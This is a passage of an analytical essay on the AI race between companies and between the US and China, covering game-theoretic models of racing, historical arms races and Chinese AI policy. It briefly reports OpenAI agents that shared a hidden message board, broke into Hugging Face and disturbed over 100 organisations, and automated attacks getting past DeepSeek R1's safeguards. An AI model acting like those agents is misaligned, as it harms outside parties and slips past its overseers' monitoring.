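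Spillovers are rarely complete, though. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to keep the system secure. A follower can also adopt a method without getting much safety from it. DeepSeek used feedback training to make R1 more helpful and harmless, yet Huang and colleagues cite a study in which automatically generated attacks got past its safeguards every time. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* finds that distillation may systematically weaken a model's safety. If so, a follower who copies a careful leader's model may end up with one that has much of the original's ability but is less safe.

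A safety method may also encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. If a filter makes a model half as dangerous, a company can accept the lower risk or use the filter to release a more dangerous model sooner. Sharma and colleagues say openly that their goal is to "enable the wide deployment" of models with advanced scientific abilities. That may be worth the risk, since such models are useful to honest scientists. But releasing them sooner offsets some of the safety gain, and in some formal models of races the extra risk cancels the gain entirely.

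The danger is greatest when a method works well enough to reassure people but fails in the cases that matter most. A leading developer can reduce this danger by publishing the method's failures along with its successes, as Anthropic did when it described how attackers had got past its first filter. But the developer can do little if a competitor ignores the failures.

### Could fewer accidents make up for a slower pace?

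Parrack argues that pacing may slow the United States only a little or not at all, because a developer that hurries has more setbacks. By pacing he means that a company spends less compute on research than it could, while still selling its existing models. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, which he says has lost "weeks to months" to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release. It has also had to notify more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents.

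Avoiding weeks to months of setbacks a year could offset a slowdown of perhaps 5 to 15%, but not the larger slowdowns that many advocates of pacing have in mind. Suppose a developer at full speed loses two months a year to setbacks and so makes ten months of progress. A slower developer that avoided every setback would match it at 83% of full speed (10 ÷ 12). If slowing down prevented only half of the setbacks, the slower developer would lose one month and have to work at 91% (10 ÷ 11). To break even at half speed, it would have to avoid six months of setbacks a year.

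Even this overstates the delay. Staff can analyse results, repair equipment and plan the next experiment during a pause, so a two-month pause sets a developer back by less than two months. Some setbacks also teach developers things they would have had to learn anyway.

It is also unclear whether slowing down would prevent such incidents. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company noticed only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If it had moved at half the speed with the same supervision, it might have missed the board for just as long. It needed better monitoring. A slower pace helps if the company uses the time to build it, but does little if the same people simply run fewer experiments.

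That is a stronger argument for safety work than for slowing down. If good monitoring causes a few days' delay and prevents a two-month pause, a company should want it even during a race. Companies may still invest too little, since much of the harm falls on others, such as the organisations that OpenAI's agents disturbed.

A Chinese developer that rushed to take advantage of an American slowdown could have accidents of its own, which would slow it down and extend the American lead. But it might avoid some of them by studying the published investigations of OpenAI's failures.

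## When is it rational to race if racing is dangerous?

A developer that races to stay in front may itself cause a disaster. People who make the overtaking argument accept that risk because they think a rival's victory would be worse. Whether they are right depends on how likely each outcome is, how bad it is and how the rival would respond. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to combine these factors.

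### One race, three games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful or to race. If they decide the same way, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Careful development never causes a disaster, while a developer racing alone causes one 20% of the time. The table shows each developer's average payoff for three invented combinations of the two remaining numbers.

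| Game | Value of a rival's safe win | Disaster risk if both race | Both careful | It races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.2 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Stag hunt | 0.7 | 30% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Chicken | 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were careful. People who make the overtaking argument usually assume this situation. In the stag hunt, losing is less bad, so a developer prefers to be careful if its rival is careful and races only if its rival races. In chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, if both developers race, the result will probably be disaster. A developer that expects its rival to race should therefore slow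 down and let it win, even though that expectation is usually a reason to race.

Each game calls for a different remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with a law that punishes racing. In a stag hunt, trust can be enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) weights each payoff by the chance that the rival will cooperate. A developer in the stag hunt above should then be careful if it sees more than a 41% chance that its rival will be. In chicken, it should be careful only if that chance is below 17%. More trust therefore makes racing more tempting, an exception that Askell and colleagues note. Each side in chicken also has a reason to sound more determined to race than it is.

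Cooperation can become rational when a prisoner's dilemma is repeated, because players can reward cooperation and punish betrayal in later rounds. But if AI advances so fast that one breakthrough decides the race, there may be no later rounds.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a stag hunt. They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A race would then risk losing control of a system stronger than any army, concentrating power dangerously inside the winning country, and provoking a war with a rival that feared defeat. Because of these dangers, they argue, neither country would want to build superintelligence if it believed that the other would not.

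Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, one country gets 2 points and the other gets 0. The printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, which would make restraint the better choice in every case, so the two figures were probably swapped. If the racer gets the 2 instead, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. Inspections could therefore prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

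That low threshold comes from valuing joint restraint five times as highly as a lone victory. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security above all, and a secure state gains little from ruling others. For a government that wants to dominate, a lone victory is worth more, which can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Even a state that wants only security might race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, building is the safer choice. But if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building it to below 10%, the United States should hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could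 lead countries to a moratorium.

### How much risk of losing is worth taking?

A leader with a head start can slow down and still win, so it needs to know how much risk of losing it should accept. Let the risk of disaster be *r* if the leader races, *s* if it slows down and still wins, and *t* if the rival wins. Slowing down raises the leader's chance of losing from zero to *q*. A safe win is again worth 1, a disaster 0 and the rival's safe win *v*. Slowing down is better if

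(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) + *q*(1 − *t*)*v* > 1 − *r*.

The left side adds up the two ways in which slowing down can end well, and the right side is the value of racing. As long as the leader prefers its own slower win to the rival's, this is the same as

*q* < (*r* − *s*) ÷ [(1 − *s*) − (1 − *t*)*v*].

Suppose, for illustration, that racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, slowing down halves it to 10%, and the rival's risk is 30%. If the rival's safe win is worth 0.3, the leader should slow down if its chance of losing is below about 14%. If that win is worth 0.8, the limit is about 29%. Even if it is worth nothing, which makes defeat as bad as a disaster, the leader should accept up to an 11% chance of losing. So refusing to accept any risk of being overtaken makes sense only if slowing down would not make the leader's own system safer.

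Warnings about a careless rival concern *t*, warnings about misuse of power concern *v*, and the effect of *t* on the limit depends on *v*. With *v* at 0.8, doubling the rival's risk from 30% to 60% lowers the limit from 29% to 17%. With *v* at 0.3, the limit falls only from 14% to 13%, because the leader already expects little good from the rival's success. A rival's carelessness is therefore a strong reason to race if the leader is a company that would otherwise be fairly content to see the rival win, but it adds little if the leader is a government that already dreads that outcome.

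Disagreement about racing may have more to do with the leader's own risk than with the rival's, so two people could agree about China and still disagree about racing. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, the risk of disaster is 75% at full speed and 40% under strict regulation. The leader should then slow down unless doing so gives it more than a 58% chance of losing, even if defeat is as bad as disaster. If racing instead carries a 2% risk, slowing down cuts it to 1%, the rival's risk is 3% and *v* is 0.3, that limit falls to 1.4%.

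The formula assumes that the leader cannot lose if it races, but the leading American companies have no such guarantee, since first place often changes hands within weeks. If a company has a 30% chance of losing even at full speed, then with the first set of numbers (*v* = 0.3) it should slow down only if its chance of losing stays below 40%. The acceptable increase is 10 percentage points instead of 14, because the company's caution helps only if it wins.

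### When developers choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which the teams themselves set the level of danger. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions *p* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *p* builds the first powerful AI, so any increase in precautions slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI is safe with probability *p* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on precautions does.

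If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same *p*. Suppose one team then cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *p* and losing is worth *p*(1 − *e*), a difference of *ep*, so the team gains ε*ep*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now less safe by ε, so the team loses ε/*n*.

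The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which gives *p* = μ/(*en*), or full precautions if that figure is above 1. They take fewer precautions when there are more teams, more enmity or a smaller role for skill.

The calculation changes if every team knows everyone's capability. Suppose the follower is Δ behind the leader, whose level of precautions is *p*. To win, the follower must choose a level slightly below *p* − Δ, so winning is worth about *p* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *p*(1 − *e*). The follower stops trying to win once *p* falls to Δ/*e*, where the two values are equal, and the leader chooses exactly that level.

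The leader is therefore never overtaken in this version, but the threat of being overtaken still raises the risk of disaster, because the leader cuts its precautions until the follower no longer wants to win. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is 80% at maximum enmity and 20% at an enmity of 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. In that case, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for a few example races.

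| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, racing is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' skill. They then have little to gain from cutting corners, but a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has a reason to do so. Full information can still be safer than partial information, as in the last row, where skill matters little and the teams are only moderately hostile.

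American AI companies are closest to the right-hand column, since they can compare their released models within days and are often only weeks apart. In this model, that combination is dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy would be a poor remedy, because it makes building trust and reaching agreements harder.

### What changes when rivals can respond

Armstrong's teams choose once, and the slightest advantage decides the race. Later models drop one or both of these assumptions.

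*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races that differ in how decisive they are, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. It finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. It also finds that information about rivals can reduce or increase the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. Publishing the size of a lead might therefore calm a race if the lead is a year but make it worse if the lead is three weeks.

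*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two countries. In the model, the country behind uses a risky technology before it catches up only if it is very capable and the two countries are bitter enemies. This weakens a common assumption behind the overtaking argument, that whoever is behind will be the most reckless.

The leader might also offer the follower something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. Such a deal can last without an outside enforcer because both sides lose if it ends. But when the rewards for being in front are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. This is probably because a follower who is close behind would rather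 try to win, while a leader who is far ahead has little need for a deal.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' full speed. There is no danger until a firm gets ahead of it, after which a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

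What happens depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which racing exposes them to disaster.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. This is the extra growth in profit that both get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, and it outweighs the danger.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer stable. The danger outweighs everything a firm gains from its own extra capability, even against a rival that always races.
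- In between, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety knowledge, but a firm that slows down alone may gain nothing. The race is then a kind of stag hunt.

In one example, *g* = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. The leader is slightly ahead and faces a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, its expected profit is 0.3396. If it races from the start, its expected profit is 0.3448, only 1.5% more. A company that cared even slightly about the harm to everyone else might decide differently, but the model leaves out such concerns.

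In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms from racing, because each knows that the other will race for good if it breaks the agreement. This works only if each firm quickly finds out when the other has broken it. If a firm can hide its progress for a time *L*, it gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other reacts. At *g* = ½, six weeks of secrecy give a three-week lead, which is as large as the gap between some of the leading American companies. Beyond a certain delay, the temptation to break the agreement is too great. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who report on a company's unreleased models.

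This is compatible with Armstrong's result that information is dangerous, because the two models describe different moments in a race. Knowing that a rival is close gives developers a reason to take risks when they can no longer change course. While they still can, the same knowledge lets them punish a rival that speeds up, which gives the rival less reason to do so. The case for openness is therefore strongest early in a race and depends on companies being able to slow down and speed up at short notice.

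### Who bears the risk?

A developer has less reason to be careful when others bear part of the harm. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from Domingos and Han in which a reckless winner can harm only itself. In every round, a company can develop safely, which costs money and moves it one step forward, or unsafely, which moves it one and a half steps. An unsafe round always earns more at the time, but it adds to the company's risk of a setback if it wins. The players don't know how many rounds the race will last.

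*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) concludes that regulating an AI race helps only under some conditions. When the race can be won quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, and rules can correct this if the risk is large enough. When the race is long, the paper finds that society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, so a strict rule for every kind of AI could do harm.

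For a disaster that reaches everyone, the mismatch is much larger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates it with an illustrative model of three companies. Each uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. The race runs from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the model, delay reduces the danger because safety knowledge keeps growing, and a disaster at any company destroys the value of all three.

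Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger that is close to the probability of disaster when both are small, before a company accepts it. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough to make up for earning the money later. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points. Its hope of taking the prize from its rivals adds another 7.5 points. A competing company therefore rejects any month of delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3 points, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

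Gan's three companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster at full speed, and in 69 months with a 6% chance under the common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others cut the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls by 18 points to 57%, about a quarter of the drop under the common rule.

Most of that reduction comes from the careful company itself. Gan's figures imply a risk of about 61% if its rivals had not reacted, so the company removes about 14 percentage points on its own and its rivals' slower pace removes another four. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's precautions count, so a careful loser makes nobody safer directly. Whether one company's restraint is pointless therefore depends partly on whether a losing company's AI could also cause the disaster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show that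 an unreleased model can do harm outside the company that developed it. This fits Gan's assumption better than Armstrong's, although the incident was far from a catastrophe.

When one of three companies slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps no matter who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that amount in the main example, so a small slowdown there has almost no effect on the others. With only two companies, the same condition implies that the rival always slows down somewhat.

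Gan also considers companies that publish every research finding immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish later and less completely, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. Still, the result shows a benefit of fast-following that the overtaking argument ignores. If followers can quickly copy a leader's work, companies gain less from coming first and have less reason to race.

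The results are less solid than the precise figures suggest. Gan took the 75% risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half of their compute on research, and chose how much an early arrival raises the chance of winning so that the model reproduced that spending. The model therefore shows what could explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that companies will race this hard. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it, to about 4%, but the reduction shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

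### When better safety leads to more risk

In a race, the extra risks that a safety method encourages can cancel its benefit or even do net harm.

A small change to Armstrong's model shows how. Take two teams with maximum enmity, no information and μ = 1.6, so that each chooses precautions of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. Suppose researchers find a way to make every shortcut less dangerous, so that the chance of disaster is *d*(1 − *p*) instead of 1 − *p*. Repeating the calculation gives a chance of success of *d*μ/(*en*). If the method removes a fifth of the danger (*d* = 0.8), the chance of success falls from 80% to 64%, because the teams respond to safer shortcuts by taking many more of them. If it removes half of the danger, they drop their precautions altogether and the chance of success is 50%. It would have to remove more than four-fifths of the danger to leave everyone better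 off.

The result is the opposite if researchers instead reduce the delay that precautions cause. If each precaution slows a team down by a fifth less, the team gains less by skipping precautions. In this example, both teams then choose full precautions, so the risk falls to zero.

This distinction matters for real safety work. Anthropic's redesigned filter made it easier to be cautious. Better methods for containing an untested AI model make recklessness less dangerous, which may encourage companies to test less. Many methods do some of both, and the model of the race is too simple to predict the balance. But it gives safety researchers who worry about races a reason to look first for ways to make caution less burdensome.

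Gan finds a much weaker effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the benefit. Gan also models raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute. The companies then put 75% into capability research instead of 50%, and the risk is still 54%. If a common rule also limited their speed, it would be 4%. This is a reason to doubt that safety audits alone would make a race safe, though they still help in Gan's model.

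### Which assumptions can anyone check?

The length of the lead is the easiest to measure, and it is now also known how much some precautions slow development. Armstrong assumes that each increase in caution brings an equal loss of speed. This is clearly wrong for a filter that barely slows development. It may be closer to the truth for measures such as waiting until researchers understand how a model works, though nobody has measured how much speed that would sacrifice. The more pessimistic results therefore apply mainly to precautions that slow development a lot.

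The value of coming first is measurable in principle. Gan's figures imply that a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, but a three-week head start raises them by only 5%. Researchers could compare these estimates with what happened to customers, revenue and hiring each time a different company took the lead. If the companies that fell behind soon recovered, the race is less decisive than its participants believe, and a short slowdown would do them little harm. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers in other industries often do better than pioneers, because they can copy what worked and avoid what did not.

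The models also differ over whether the race ends. In Armstrong's, it ends when one team wins. But companies may keep trying to stay ahead of each other, in which case a company that loses the lead can win it back. The threshold formula would then overstate how bad it is to lose the lead. It would be about right if self-improving AI made the first lead permanent, but nobody can yet test whether it would.

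The benefit of slowing down, *r* − *s*, matters most in the formula and is among the hardest to measure. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of catastrophic risk of 5 to 10%, far below the 75% in the main example. The survey question is broader, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Gan's model cannot explain why companies race at the assumed speed if the risk is below about 12%. Even a reliable estimate of the risk at full speed would not show how much a slowdown would reduce it, because that depends on whether researchers use the extra time to learn something that makes the next model safer.

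The value of a rival's safe victory, *v*, is partly a moral judgement, so facts can narrow it down but not settle it. A rival that wants cheap AI for its factories is less frightening than one that wants to rule the world, and would also race differently. The models mostly leave out such differences. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the contest between the United States and China, lists among its limitations that the two players are identical and learn about safety at the same fixed rate. Real rivals may want different things, and one may not be trying to build superintelligence at all.

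## Is the rival running the same race?

The overtaking argument assumes a rival who wants the same prize and is close enough to win it. American leaders wrongly assumed this about Germany during the Second World War and about the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, and they carried on for other reasons after they found out. They also underestimated a rival when the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb years sooner than they expected.

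### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and some of the world's best physicists were still in Germany when the war began. Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe this fear as the main motive of most scientists who pressed for an American bomb.

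In June 1942, President Roosevelt approved the industrial effort that became the Manhattan Project, while Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The German armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed its raw materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield and Ruhl attribute the German decision to Hitler. Other histories give more weight to Speer and to the German army, which had given up control of the research earlier that year. German physicists continued on a small scale but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

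The Allies learned slowly that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. By early 1944 British intelligence believed that German work amounted to small-scale research, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. His Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies through Europe. In late November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. In his 1947 memoir *Alsos*, Goudsmit recalled remarking to an American officer that the United States would not have to use its own bomb now, and the officer answering that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

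Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the bomb project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he heard in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave and was gone by the end of the year. Almost none of his colleagues followed him. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

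The government had its own reasons to continue. It was still fighting Japan, and it had committed most of the two billion dollars the project would cost. Rotblat also remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. The first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. This is a sound defence, because a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a large effort. But it only defends the decision to start. By December 1944 the original reason had gone, but there were enough new reasons for the project to continue.

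### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence estimates over the next year suggested that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles by about 1960 and 500 a year or two later. Experts feared that the Soviets could use this lead to blackmail the world or destroy American forces in a surprise attack, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 election campaign. The US Army and Navy thought the Soviet force was much smaller, but Belfield and Ruhl write that this dissent was sidelined.

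In September 1961, after a year of satellite photographs, a new National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, recalled a lower figure in a 2017 memoir that Belfield and Ruhl quote. He wrote that the estimate counted four Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. Four is close to what historians now think the Soviets had deployed. Either way, the United States was ahead, by 1.6 to 1 using the estimate's highest figure and by about 10 to 1 using Ellsberg's.

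The American build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and another 656 on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that this was more than the country needed. He explained that in 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but had the factories to build many more. American planners had no evidence that the Soviets intended to, but had insured against it.

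McNamara's explanation is the most respectable reason for racing against a rival who may not be racing. A rival can change its intentions quickly, so a cautious planner prepares for what it could do. But almost any large industrial country could do a great deal, so this reasoning sets no obvious limit on how much to prepare.

McNamara also thought that each side's build-up drove the other's, but historians and strategists dispute this. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States had not instigated an arms race. War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies, two of them highly classified, that grew out of similar doubts that the two sides were reacting to each other. So it is uncertain how many fewer missiles the Soviets would have built if the Americans had stopped at a few hundred,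 but it is much clearer that the Americans kept building after they found the gap was imaginary.

### When the rival was closer than expected

In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could test an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and would most likely do so in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. The shock helped persuade President Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb.

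Espionage partly explains the mistake. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets detailed information about the American design. Belfield and Ruhl conclude that the Soviets could not have built a bomb so quickly without the American sprint. The effort to beat Germany, which was not racing, therefore helped the Soviet Union, an actual rival, catch up sooner. AI companies face a similar danger if they hurry to build a model that a competitor can then steal.

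Within a few years, the Americans went from predicting far too many Soviet missiles to predicting too few. Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed and found that the forecasts were usually too low. Observers seem to have overcorrected for their earlier mistake.

Observers have also misjudged Chinese AI. Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, too many Americans believed that China could only copy or could not make breakthroughs without the best chips, and observers then overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, according to the journal American Affairs. In July 2026, Kimi K3 surprised even Amodei, who had long warned about Chinese competition.

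The Americans misjudged what Germany was trying to do. They knew the Soviets wanted a bomb, but misjudged how fast the Soviets could build one. Public tests make China's progress in AI easier to follow than Soviet progress on the bomb was in 1949, at least for models that developers release, but China's intentions are harder to establish.

### What China is aiming for

In most versions of the argument, the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that current methods are enough to reach it soon. The government mainly wants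 businesses to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a huge state project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, refers only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are useful because they spread through the economy. The article also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's AI chips.

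How China uses its advanced chips is better evidence of whether it has a secret project than its published plans are. The government could easily leave such a project out of a plan, but it could not match the American laboratories without a large share of the country's advanced chips. Researchers would probably notice if other Chinese companies suddenly lost access to theirs.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), goes further and calls the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He says the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States, and that many of those who promote the story of a US-China race profit from it. Transformer reports an early example from 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence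 officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Transformer's article is not an independent check on Ó hÉigeartaigh, since its author wrote a paper with him. The companies' self-interest doesn't prove them wrong. But much of the evidence for a Chinese race comes from people who want something from Washington, so it is important to distinguish Chinese policy from what Americans say about it.

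At least one important Chinese laboratory, DeepSeek, does seem to have the same goal as its American competitors. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the company puts AGI before profit. According to Now Finance's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*, he said DeepSeek would put little into video generation and similar products and concentrate on coding agents and other general agents. Liang thinks today's AI mainly lacks the ability to keep learning from experience. Once models have it, he expects them to help develop more advanced AI, which is the same route to faster progress that Anthropic describes.

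These remarks come from a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* reports that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript, although a Chinese newspaper says one of the company's institutional investors did. A founder raising money also has a reason to sound ambitious. But Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI to investors, and emphasizing research over revenue would be an odd way to attract anyone who wanted quick returns.

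The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese government also wants to build AGI, and that it is combining this with AI adoption in one state-directed project. Part of its evidence is a claim by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is certain and that the ultimate goal is superintelligence. That shows what Alibaba wants, or wants people to think it wants, but it is weak evidence of what the Communist Party wants. The paper's broader point is more persuasive, because a government that wants AI throughout its economy also has reasons to want better models. A policy of adoption therefore doesn't mean that China is indifferent to building frontier models.

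Beijing's attitude also shows signs of changing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, cites public reports that the government was considering limits on the export of the country's most advanced models, but the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to stop releasing them openly. The government would have less reason to consider such limits if it saw AI as just another industrial technology.

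The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and that China's government has so far cared more about using AI. That is enough to expect Chinese models to keep improving if American companies slow down, because DeepSeek doesn't need an order from Beijing to continue. There is much less support for the fear that a national crash programme would overtake the Americans during a pause. Money is one limit on the Chinese companies. Transformer puts Zhipu's total funding at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

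Chips are a tighter limit. Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint, and Asia Society found that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign hardware. McNamara's rule of preparing for what a rival could do therefore gives less cause for alarm here than it did in 1961. The Soviet Union had its own missile factories, whereas China could not make the necessary chips for some time, even if it decided tomorrow to race for superintelligence.

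If the United States races, such a decision might become more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" but may feel forced to if the story of a race takes hold. Transformer describes a small example of how this could happen. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* points out that a country can easily win a race when nobody else is running, but asks what it would then do while the others caught up.

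The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race for survival either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip exports, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build AGI if it were convinced that the first country to build it would dominate the world.

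OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are openly trying to build the same kind of system for many of the same customers. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about China, the argument is weaker for governments but just as strong for companies worried about American rivals.

### How China responded to the slowdown calls

Chinese officials responded within two days to Amodei's September 2026 essay, which called for a slower pace of AI development and tighter limits on China's access to chips. Most of the replies were about the chip limits. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering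 and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

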